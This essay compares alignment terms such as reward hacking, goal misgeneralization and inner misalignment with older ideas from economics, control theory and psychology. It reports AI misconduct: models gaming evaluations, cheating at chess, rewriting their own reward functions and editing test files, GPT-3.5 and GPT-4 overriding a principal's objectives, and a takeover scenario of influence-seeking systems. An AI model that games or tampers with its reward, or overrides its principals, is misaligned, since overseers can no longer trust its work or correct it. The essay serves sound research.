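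Alignment researchers have mostly acknowledged economics when writing about reward hacking, contrary to the charge that they reinvented its ideas without credit. When Amodei and colleagues widened the meaning of "reward hacking" in 2016, they called their example of a robot that wastes bleach a case of Goodhart's law and credited the economics literature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the work on incomplete contracts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Holmstrom and Milgrom, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model within the principal-agent tradition. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with interpreting the reward model as a contract, though it describes their work as mostly conceptual.

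A fairer complaint is that early credit went to a slogan rather than to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which explains when a bonus does harm. The model was 27 years old when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommended it to alignment researchers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) similarly argues that what AI researchers now call scheming was already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for self-interested agents.

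The borrowed term "Goodhart's law" is also ambiguous, because people use it for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Suppose a firm hires people by their scores on a test. The top scorer is probably able but also lucky, so will tend to be less able than the score suggests (the regressional variant). The link between scores and ability may hold for ordinary scores but not for very high ones (extremal). Coaching may raise scores without raising ability (causal). Applicants who want the job may cheat (adversarial).

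The adversarial variant is the closest to the principal-agent problem because only it requires someone with a goal of their own. When Gao and colleagues merely picked the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model, nothing was trying to cheat. In such a case, some of the gap between an answer's score and its quality is regressional, as it is when a firm hires a lucky applicant. The extremal variant is close to distribution shift, since it concerns a relationship that holds in familiar conditions and fails in unfamiliar ones. "Goodhart's law" can therefore refer to both inner and outer alignment failures.

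In 2023 Yohan John and colleagues proposed the name "proxy failure" for what they regard as one phenomenon that many fields had discovered separately. They find it wherever a regulator with a goal uses a proxy to steer or select agents, and their examples include performance targets, addiction and peacocks' tails. The name makes it easier to search across fields. But the firm would still need Manheim and Garrabrant's distinctions to choose a remedy, because it would deal with lucky applicants by testing them again and with cheats by guarding the test.

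### The multitask model in 2026

Recent work applies the economic models to language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) called incomplete contracting underexplored in research on them. Economists have also studied language models for other reasons. In 2025, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin analysed how a company should price them, which concerns the company's relationship with its customers rather than with the model.

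Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn to the relationship between designer and model. They describe theirs as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An AI system divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and brevity, and its evaluators measure only some of them. If *w* is how much the designers value a quality and *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, the system behaves as if the quality had the weight

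λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives its behaviour rather than the designers' own goal. For a quality that nobody evaluates, *r* is 0. Wang and Huang prove that such qualities never get more effort than the designers would want, and generally get less.

Wang and Huang argue that AI adds to the older theory because designers can inspect the evaluator. An employee can only guess how a manager weighs punctuality against tact, but a reward model is a network, so designers can compute how sensitive it is to each quality. They therefore propose an index, the weight above divided by *w*, to predict before release where a system will go wrong. They say that an index above 1 means too much effort.

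That last step fails because effort spent on one quality is unavailable for the others. Suppose the designers value pleasing the user, accuracy and originality equally, with *w* = 1 for each. The evaluation rewards them at 10, 1.5 and 0, and λ is one half, so the indices are 5.5, 1.25 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the designers would want a third of the effort on each, but the system puts about 94 percent into pleasing the user, 5 percent into accuracy and 1 percent into originality. Accuracy gets far too little effort even though its index is above 1, so the index is informative only when compared across qualities. The result about unevaluated qualities still holds.

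Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems use more tools, because designers have to check each tool and how each pair of tools works together. If every pair matters, 10 tools require 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 100 tools require 5,050. Designers who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the required checks with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. This assumes that every interaction needs its own check, but a single test of the final result might catch many faults.

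The paper also widens the term "reward hacking" to cover any shortfall in a quality that isn't evaluated. Under that definition, a helpful model that is slightly less original than its designers would like is a reward hacker, even though it has exploited nothing. Wang and Huang add new names too, conjecturing that a sufficiently capable system will move from a "Goodhart regime", in which it games the evaluation, to a "Campbell regime", in which it degrades the evaluation system itself. This looks very much like the 2018 distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering, so borrowing between fields can create duplicate names as well as remove them.

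### Does agency theory predict a catastrophe?

If economists already have a theory of these failures, its predictions should apply to AI as well as its vocabulary. The economist Robin Hanson relied on this argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Paul Christiano. Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, those proxies diverge from what people want, and some systems seek influence until humans lose control.

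Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the extra that agents can earn because their principals can't see everything they know and do. He thought it plausible that rents and losses would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that people who delegate twice as much lose about twice as much and still benefit overall. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they typically find only modest rents. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who is not obviously worse off choosing smarter advisers. He thought anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

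Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson assumed institutions or rivals would keep AI agents from abusing their position. Human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so a child monarch with able advisers, for example, is safe only if someone can punish the advisers.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the economic literature and consulted several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use the accumulated wealth and influence against people's interests. Agency models do not cover what agents do with their earnings.

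Carlier and Davidson also considered the older fear of a sudden accident, in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers did not foresee. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, so such accidents cannot happen. A model can instead include a principal who is unaware of some actions, but the harm then follows almost directly from that assumption. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that a small change in a model's assumptions can completely change the best contract.

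Hanson answered in the comments that one can say the same of any theory, since all theories make assumptions that might be wrong. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much. He also pointed out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions.

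Hanson is right that simplicity is not a defect, but the standard models leave out designers' ignorance of what a system can do, and the boat is a small example of that ignorance. Agency theory explains why a system that optimizes a partial measure neglects whatever the measure omits. It gives much less guidance on how bad the neglect will be when designers don't know what the system can do, so optimists and pessimists both have to base their estimates on something else.

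### Goals that come out of training

All of this concerns faulty objectives. Whether economists also described inner misalignment first depends on whether their models allow for an agent whose training produced its goals.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted a "seemingly critical difference" between employees and AI systems. Employees arrive with their own goals, whereas designers choose an AI system's goals. They argued that the analogy still holds because an AI's goal comes from its stated reward function, which may differ from what its designers want. This mismatch is outer misalignment. The argument assumes that the system will pursue the stated reward, which it fails to do in inner misalignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise assume a robot that optimizes exactly the proxy it receives.

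Wang and Huang's formula cannot represent a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the far wall. It allows behaviour to reflect only a mixture of what the evaluation rewards and what the designers want, with λ setting the proportions. If reaching the wall earns no reward and is worth nothing to the designers, its weight is 0 for every value of λ.

One could instead treat the learned goal as something the agent brings to the job, as employees do. Phelps and Ranson took this approach in a 2023 study of language models, which are usually trained before anyone assigns them a particular task. According to the abstract, reproduced in a comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Agency theory can then describe a misaligned system once it has goals, but this approach does not explain where those goals came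 from. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus changes what the contractor does but not their preferences, whereas training on a reward can change what a system will pursue after the reward is gone.

Incomplete contracts don't seem to fit the coin example any better. The training levels left open what to do when the coin was somewhere else, but the reward function, which plays the part of the contract, rewarded the agent for getting the coin wherever it was. Getting the coin was also the only task the designers rewarded, and they measured it perfectly, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would have predicted that the agent would get it.

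## The view that control theory described these failures first

Economic models take an agent's goals as given, so they suit the boat better than the coin agent. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, may describe these failures better. Since the 1960s, control engineers have studied how much anyone can learn about a system from limited data, and which objectives a given way of steering could serve. Some alignment terms could therefore refer to problems that engineers had already described.

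### Wiener's warning

The oldest text in this dispute is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener warned people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. In one of his examples, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points, as the CoastRunners boat did, but sacrifices national survival. In another, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

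Wiener also touched on distribution shift. He wrote that the military machine has to learn from games because enough experience of real push-button war would probably wipe out humanity. He added that even if someone could collect that experience, the techniques of war would change too much in the meantime for it to apply. But he did not describe a machine that receives the right score and learns the wrong goal from it.

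Wiener's warning was about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time, a condition that later quotations tend to drop. He compared people in that position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the warning and returns to it at the end, but replaces the passage about speed with an ellipsis. On LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* points out how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Alignment researchers inherited Wiener's warning and credit him for it.

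### What the data can settle

In control theory, the plant is the system that engineers control, such as a factory, an aircraft or a heating system. In system identification, engineers build a mathematical model of the plant from records of its inputs and outputs. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin introduced a condition on these records known as persistent excitation. Roughly, the inputs must vary enough for the records to fit only one model.

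Suppose an output depends on two inputs:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

If the inputs were equal in every record, then *y* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, and the records determine only the sum of the weights. True weights of (1, 0) and learned weights of (0, 1) fit the records equally well.

For CoinRun, *x*₁ is the direction of the coin, *x*₂ is the direction of the end of the level, and the output is the direction the agent runs. Left is 1 and right is −1.

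| Situation | Inputs | "Go to the coin", weights (1, 0) | "Go to the end", weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: both lie to the right | (−1, −1) | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Test: the agent has passed the coin | (1, −1) | 1 (left) | −1 (right) |

Gradient descent, a common training method, changes each weight in proportion to its own input. With equal inputs, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ stays at its starting value. That difference is the output for the inputs (1, −1), so in this example the starting weights alone determine what the system does in the new situation, however long it trains.

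More records of the same kind would not help, but a single record with unequal inputs would. If the inputs (1, −1) gave an output of 1, then *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1. Since the sum is also 1, the weights must be (1, 0). Engineers can test for this before fitting anything, by computing

Σ*x*₁² · Σ*x*₂² − (Σ*x*₁*x*₂)²,

where each sum runs over all the records. The result is 0 if the inputs were always equal, and a positive number if the records can separate the two weights. Real measurements contain noise, which is why the excitation has to be persistent and one odd record is seldom enough. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels supplied the same kind of missing variation.

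The parallel is good but has a limit. In the noiseless example, any exception is enough to identify the true weights, but the maze agent that had learned to go to the corner kept using location even when the cheese was often some distance from it. Persistent excitation guarantees that the data single out one model from a family the engineer has assumed in advance. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on those data will learn that model, because that also depends on the network's inductive biases. Alignment researchers would most like a theory of these biases.

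Engineers have also long known that what makes a system work well can make it learn badly. An adaptive controller updates its model of the plant while it runs. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that such a controller tends to hold the plant at a fixed point or on a fixed path, so the data it collects may be too uniform to identify the model. With noise, the model's parameters can drift while everything seems fine, and then the plant's behaviour suddenly deteriorates in what engineers call a burst. Some engineers have argued that wrong parameters do not matter as long as the output stays on target, an argument that could also have been made for the coin agent before the coin was moved.

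Self-driving cars had a related problem. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a program that learns to steer in a racing game by copying a person. The person stays near the middle of the road, so the program rarely sees the view from the edge. One small mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs in a fraction ε of familiar situations, the number of mistakes it makes in *T* decisions can grow like *T*²ε rather than *T*ε. The solution is to let the program drive while the person supplies the right steering for wherever it ends up. With the same number of examples, ordinary training produced three or four failures per lap and the interactive method almost none. More varied data again solved the problem. But a car that leaves the road is no longer driving competently,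 so this was not goal misgeneralization.

### From behaviour back to an objective

Persistent excitation concerns models of how a plant responds. The cost function in optimal control is closer to a goal. Engineers choose this function and derive the control law (their term for a policy) that minimizes it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for certain linear systems with quadratic cost functions.

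The answer is usually more than one cost, and the difference can matter. Suppose a pilot keeps a barge in the middle of a channel. If *x* is the barge's distance from the middle and *u* its sideways speed, the pilot steers by the rule *u* = −2*x*. Here are two costs the pilot might be minimizing, each added up over time:

- cost A: 4*x*² + *u*²
- cost B: 4*x*² + 2*xu* + *u*²

In still water, the extra term in B adds up to the change in *x*², which depends only on where the barge starts and finishes. It is the same for every way of steering back to the middle, so both costs make the pilot's rule optimal. If a current pushes the barge outwards at a speed equal to *x*, the best rule becomes about *u* = −3.24*x* under cost A and about *u* = −2.73*x* under cost B. An observer could therefore tell the costs apart by watching the pilot on a short trip in the current, but not by watching for any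 length of time in still water.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, met the same difficulty when trying to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, and called it degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that it can be overcome in problems where the agent's reward includes a bonus for some randomness in its choices. The observer needs demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, which would also resolve the two-input example.

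Control theorists also found early that it means little for behaviour to be optimal for some objective. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost, provided the cost may include a term like 2*xu*. Even a clumsy linear controller of this kind is therefore optimal for some odd quadratic cost. The same problem weakens Hubinger's later notion of a "behavioural objective".

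*An Invitation to Imitation* recommends the older name "inverse optimal control" over "inverse reinforcement learning", which it calls "somewhat misleading". Reinforcement learning treats the plant (the system being controlled) as unknown, whereas these methods usually assume a known plant and an unknown reward, so the problem they invert is optimal control. The chapter also favors the older name because it preserves the connection with Kalman. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the field only to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and Russell, and do not cite Kalman, so the complaint about lost credit has some merit.

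But inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning aren't quite the same problem. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, use both names for their own method, but point out that Kalman was interested in stability and that the control-theoretic approach "does not actually use data". That approach starts from a complete control law, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what an expert did. Kalman has priority on the question of which cost functions fit a given control law, but not on learning what people want by watching them, though a reader who treats the names as synonyms could easily credit him with both.

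### Good regulators

The idea of mesa-optimizers may also have a precedent in control theory. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. If this were true in a strong sense, engineers would have known in 1970 that success at a task forces a machine to have a particular internal structure. People who worry about mesa-optimizers suspect roughly the same of training.

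The theorem proves much less. Suppose a disturbance *s* can be 1, 2 or 3, and the outcome is *s* + *r*, where *r* is the regulator's response. A regulator that always responds with −*s* holds the outcome at 0. The "model" is only the rule that pairs each disturbance with a response, so a lookup table with three entries would be enough. The theorem also requires the regulator to be simple, which excludes regulators that choose at random between equally good responses. It doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat reacts to the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than to whatever disturbed it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result fairly simple and worth knowing, but also calls some of the original paper's claims misleading and reports a continuing debate over whether the result shows what its title asserts.

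In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth tries to repair the theorem by giving a condition under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model. The regulator has to compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns which task it will face. If there are enough possible tasks, a few stored responses won't cover them, so it has to store a summary of the system instead. Wentworth openly borrows from alignment here, comparing this condition to the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a similar bottleneck can force a network to become a mesa-optimizer.

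Even the repaired theorem is about models, not goals. A regulator with an accurate model of the channel could use that model to keep the barge in the middle or run it aground. The theorem assumes that the regulator does as well as possible by a standard fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a regulator that has acquired a different standard.

### The case for formal control theory

The most direct recent advocate is Perrier (2025), whose *Out of Control* argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. According to Perrier, researchers mostly report observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare, and they lack a common scheme for showing how methods applied to different parts of an AI system affect one another. Perrier proposes a ten-layer scheme, from hardware to society, with control theory as the common mathematics. Specifying cost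 functions and constraints carefully is supposed to help with specification gaming. For generalization failures, Perrier recommends robust control, which designs controllers to perform acceptably even when their model of the system they control is somewhat wrong.

Perrier's complaint is more that control theory has been neglected than that its ideas have been reinvented. Perrier keeps the names "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralisation" and wants to add methods. The names still cause trouble, as one of the two works Perrier cites for goal misgeneralisation is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, whose theorem concerns a robot that faithfully optimizes a faulty proxy.

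Perrier's worked example shows how much the method has to assume. The example treats a language model's parameters as the plant, training updates as the controls, and a score for something like toxicity as the output. It assumes that the score depends linearly on the parameters, through coefficients the designers know, and that the designers have already chosen the score's target value. Standard results then give the best controller and the best way to estimate what it can't observe. But a toxicity score that nobody can game would leave no specification gaming to prevent, and a known, linear link between parameters and behaviour would rule out surprising generalization.

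Perrier anticipates both worries. Perrier answers critics who think AI systems are too complex for this mathematics by saying that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield useful bounds. Other critics expect any formal objective to fall to Goodhart's law. Perrier replies that every approach based on optimization has this problem, and that worst-case methods can allow for attempts at gaming. In the first part of this reply, Perrier concedes that control theory has no special way to find the right objective. The second part depends on the designers knowing what to guard against, and OpenAI's researchers had not thought of the lagoon. Robust control typically gives its guarantees for errors within stated bounds.

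The two fields have also long differed in the standard they set. *An Invitation to Imitation* notes that control theorists often require a controller to be good for all possible inputs, while machine learning researchers accept that this is impossible when inputs are as varied as camera images, and settle for good results on average. Judging by the average lets a proxy survive training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for reducing goal misgeneralization partly returns to the control theorists' standard by training against an adversary that searches for the worst levels.

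### What control theory takes as given

The best sceptical reply comes from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote the 2000 paper with Ng. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he lists control theory with economics, statistics and operations research as disciplines that can't tell anyone how to identify the purposes people really want. They all assume that objectives are "simply implanted into the machine". He makes a similar criticism of his own field in *If We Succeed* (2022), which describes AI as having optimized "a fixed, known objective" since its beginning.

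Russell adds a technical reason why nobody in optimal control had to think about uncertain objectives. Suppose a robot believes there is a 60 percent chance that its owner wants coffee. Coffee is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −1 if not, so on average it is worth 0.2, and the robot should make some. A robot that was certain coffee is worth 0.2 would do the same. The uncertainty makes no difference unless the robot can learn more. If it can ask first, and asking lowers the value by 0.1, it should ask, because it would then make coffee only if the owner wants it, for an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The robot that is certain has no reason to ask. In standard control problems there is no one to ask, so their designers could replace an uncertain objective with its average.

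With that in mind, one can go through the terms:

| Engineering idea | Nearest idea in alignment | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's wrong purpose | Outer misalignment | Inherited, with citation |
| Persistent excitation | Varied data as a cure for goal misgeneralization | Found again, by way of underspecification in machine learning |
| Inverse optimal control | Inverse reinforcement learning | Related problems; some researchers cite Kalman and others do not |
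| Many costs fit one control law | Behaviour does not determine a goal | Found again |
| Good regulator theorem | Bottlenecks that force internal structure | Wentworth cites both |
| None in standard optimal control | Inner misalignment, strict sense | The engineer writes the controller's objective |
| None in standard optimal control | Reward tampering | The cost is not a signal that the controller receives |

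"Found again" may be too strong even where it applies, since the fields were never fully separate. *When control meets large language models* (2026) traces the term "reinforcement learning" to work in the 1960s on adaptive controllers and pattern recognizers that learned by trial and error. The borrowing continues in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which takes from cybernetics the notion of variety, roughly the range of responses available to a system. Variety lets a system counteract disturbances, alignment keeps its parts working towards the right goals, and enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. This distinction is close to the two axes of *2-D Robustness*, but it came seven years later, so it is not evidence that cyberneticians drew the distinction first.

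Control theory lacks the concept of strict inner misalignment, not just a name for it. Many factories use model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly searches possible plans for the one with the lowest predicted cost. Such a controller is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it can't be a misaligned mesa-optimizer, because an engineer wrote its objective. If the engineer wrote the wrong objective, the failure is the one Wiener described.

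The problem changes when the controller has to learn its cost. Suppose an autopilot watches the barge's pilot, who is minimizing cost A, and infers cost B, which fits everything the pilot does in still water. When the current starts, the autopilot steers optimally for cost B and pursues a goal the pilot never wanted, even though the demonstrations were faultless. Kalman's mathematics describes the ambiguity exactly, but his problem did not include an autopilot that had to choose one of the costs and act on it in new conditions.

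## What duplicate names cost readers, and attempts to agree on terms

Kalman's 1964 paper contains part of the mathematics behind the coin agent's ambiguity, but a search for "goal misgeneralization" would not find it. Critics of duplicate names say that readers miss relevant work this way, and researchers then repeat it. They also say that a shared word can hide disagreement, and that people spend time on definitions that they could have spent on experiments. Researchers have measured how little people agree on words, but not in alignment. There is less evidence for the other problems, and some of it concerns insularity more than names.

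### Searching for a name

In the 1980s, computer users usually had to type the exact word that a system's designer had chosen for a command or an object. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people choose when nobody has told them the right one. In all five domains they tested, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Their simulations suggested that a system that accepts only its designer's favourite word will fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations. Patrick Durusau, who blogs about indexing and search, reports that in the group's 1983 study, random pairs of people used the same word for an object only 10 to 20 percent of the time.

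A short calculation shows what such figures imply. If a share *p*ᵢ of people use the *i*-th name for something, two people picked at random use the same name with probability

Σ *p*ᵢ².

If everyone chose among five equally popular names, two people would pick the same one with probability 0.20, so a lower figure means that more than five names are in use. As an invented example from alignment, suppose that half of all writers call the boat's behaviour "reward hacking", 30 percent call it "specification gaming" and 20 percent call it "outer misalignment". Two writers would then use the same name with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If each paper used only one name, a reader who searched for "reward hacking" would find half of the literature.

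Furnas and colleagues recommended aliases rather than a search for a better single word, since no word covers most people's choices. With aliases, every word people try leads to the same place. According to passages that Durusau reprints from the 1987 paper, rich lists of aliases can raise success rates by factors of three to five.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem within alignment. The people in these studies chose words spontaneously, whereas researchers learn theirs from earlier papers, and today's search engines cover full texts. Papers also tend to mention the competing names. For example, *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI* (2026) discusses "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" under one heading and credits Krakovna and Amodei respectively. A reader who knew only one name would learn the other there.

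Skalse and colleagues' paper has two titles. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the one with "Reward Hacking", while that of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the one with "reward gaming". A reader comparing the two bibliographies could take one paper for two. The name "reward gaming" is also still in use. The subtitle of *CheatBench* (2026) describes it as measuring "reward gaming in AI agents". Under the 2018 division, such a benchmark would leave out agents that tamper with their reward, but a reader can't tell from the subtitle whether the name has that meaning here.

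The risk is larger between fields, because someone writing about optimal control has no reason to use alignment terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not mention Kalman, which is the kind of omission we would expect, but nobody has shown that the change of name caused it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may have known his work and thought it too distant to cite.

### Work that other fields had already done

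The most detailed complaint about missed literature is *Alignment Gaps*, a 2024 post by an employee of the telecommunications company Ericsson. It matches four alignment topics with older academic research and concludes that alignment papers often fail to cite relevant works "that do not use the typical Alignment terminology".

One of the topics is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges which of them gave the best information. Argumentation researchers had already studied similar exchanges for about two decades, using "dialogue games" that specify which agent may speak, which replies are allowed, and which claims stand at the end. The original debate paper did not mention this work, and other researchers later formalized debate with the same kind of framework. Another topic is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out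 what computations a network has learned. According to the post, researchers in this field neglect formal verification, a family of methods for proving statements such as "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one".

The debate example is good evidence that researchers missed a head start, but weaker evidence that they repeated work, since the post does not identify any results derived twice. The author calls the exercise a quick scouting and an informed guess, biased towards formal methods, and gives several reasons for the gaps. Some writers did not know the older work, some may have left it out on purpose, and some knew part of it and dismissed the rest. Different vocabulary would explain only the first of these.

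One commenter compared the complaint to asking a paper on human psychology why it had not cited a paper on mice. Psychologists should know that research on mice exists, but a paragraph about mice in every paper would help nobody. The author replied that researchers don't have to cite everything that is generally relevant, but that they should search for closely related work "at least by similar keywords" and then mention what they find, explain why it doesn't apply, or try using it. This is reasonable advice, but it works worst in the cases the post is about, because someone who has never heard of a dialogue game has no similar keyword to search for.

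Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a related complaint from researchers in natural language processing, who said that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with mainstream academic venues and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article attributes this separation from academia to speed, money and social ties. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier. Researchers outside academia told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that they avoided machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write conference papers, and were too busy.

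On this account, the vocabularies differ because people read and publish in different places, and a shared glossary would not lead them to read each other's papers.

Neither text discusses goal misgeneralization or reward hacking, and research on these failures has a better record. Krueger co-authored both Langosco and colleagues' paper on the coin agent and Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable rewards, which appeared at large machine-learning conferences. Papers on these failures have also mostly credited neighbouring fields, though they were slow to use economists' theory.

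### What psychologists have counted

Psychology has far more names than AI alignment. In their article on the "jingle-jangle jungle", Wulff and Mata cite an analysis of a database of psychological tests that found more than 38,000 constructs (the traits or states that tests are meant to measure) and 43,000 measures, most of them seldom used. They say this makes it hard for researchers to choose a measure, for large projects to combine data, and for editors to judge whether a proposed construct is new. These harms are plausible, but counts of names and tests don't show how much time or money anyone lost.

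Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, counted mismatches between the names of personality scales and their content. They used a public collection of questionnaires with 4,452 items grouped into 459 scales, whose names gave 277 distinct labels. A language model turned each item and label into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The researchers averaged the lists for each scale's items to get a list for the scale. They could then compare any two scales by name and by content using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

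| | Similarity of the labels | Similarity of the scales' content |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate jingle fallacy | At least 0.50 | At most 0.37 |
| Candidate jangle fallacy | At most 0.25 | At least 0.64 |

These thresholds are based on the assumption that the collection measures between 5 and 100 different things, a choice Wulff and Mata call arbitrary but principled. They checked the model's predictions against the actual correlations between people's answers. For material the model had not seen in training, the correlation between predicted and actual values was about 0.63.

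They found 340 candidate jingle fallacies (similar names for different things) and 164 candidate jangle fallacies (different names for the same thing) among roughly 105,000 pairs of scales. The totals changed with the thresholds, but the proportion of jingles to jangles stayed similar. Jingles were about twice as common in this collection, although psychologists complain more about jangles. Most of the jingles involved near-synonyms, such as "friendliness" and "amiability", where one scale has items about bad moods and the other has items about warming up to people quickly. Only about 6 percent involved a single construct name.

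Wulff and Mata then let a program regroup the scales and assign new labels. With 150 groups, 136 jingles and 18 jangles remained. With 68 groups, there were 215 jingles and 13 jangles. Both results beat the original labels, but the step from 150 names to 68 removed five jangles and added 79 jingles. (The paper gives the original total as 504 in one place and 540 in another, so the 68-label version cut it by either 55 or 58 percent.)

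This trade-off is the finding most likely to apply to alignment, since it follows from having fewer names than kinds of thing. The numbers don't apply, because alignment has perhaps two dozen competing names and no questionnaires. The method would also need care, because Wulff and Mata warn that texts with similar meanings can describe different things, such as the feeling of stress and the body's hormonal response to it. It would probably place "inner misalignment" in the strict sense close to "goal misgeneralization", because writers explain both with the same coin example, although only the first requires the system to search internally.

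Psychologists have a more demanding test. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends that researchers predict in advance how two measures should correlate with other variables, then check whether the correlations are equal or different as predicted. An alignment version might score many models on how often they flatter users, edit tests and tamper with rewards, and see whether the scores rise and fall together and respond to the same training. When Højmark and colleagues trained two models to alter test files, one sided with its grader much more often and the other only slightly more. This suggests that the scores might not move together, but two models are far too few to test it.

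Hartman gives a reason to expect that splitting a term will not end the argument over it. Organizational psychologists divided "commitment" to an employer into three kinds, partly because one word covered several sorts of attachment. The new names fixed that ambiguity, but Hartman cites a meta-analysis in which two of the three kinds, emotional attachment and a sense of obligation, correlated at about 0.63, which raised the suspicion that they were not distinct. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues doubted that the line between "reward gaming" and "reward tampering" was sharp.

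### False agreement

A shared name is most harmful when people stop checking what it refers to. Something close to this happened in Shah's quiz, where researchers used the same two words but gave incompatible answers. They changed their minds fairly quickly once they talked about it.

The same confusion could arise in reviews of evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts two quite different studies under the heading "reward hacking". In Bondarenko and others' 2025 study, fully trained reasoning models cheated at chess. In a 2024 study, language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable environments went on to rewrite their own reward function in less than 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining them to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

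The two results do not directly support each other, although the heading alone might suggest that they do. The chess study did not examine what training had rewarded, and the other study used an artificial curriculum. The review avoids this confusion by judging each study separately. It rates the chess result "weakly plausible" and lists "imprecise property definition" among its weaknesses, along with questionable prompting and too little variety in the prompts. This is one of the few cases where an outside assessor has counted vague terms against a particular alignment study.

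### Time spent on definitions

Between 2020 and early 2023, Hubinger, Wentworth, Ngo and Shah each published a post on what "inner" and "outer" alignment mean or should mean. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco proposed calling Hubinger's usage "objective-focused" and Shah's "generalization-focused". The dispute over "reward hacking" followed in 2025, and Ngo returned to the subject in 2026. None of these posts ended the discussion, and later posts drew on several of them.

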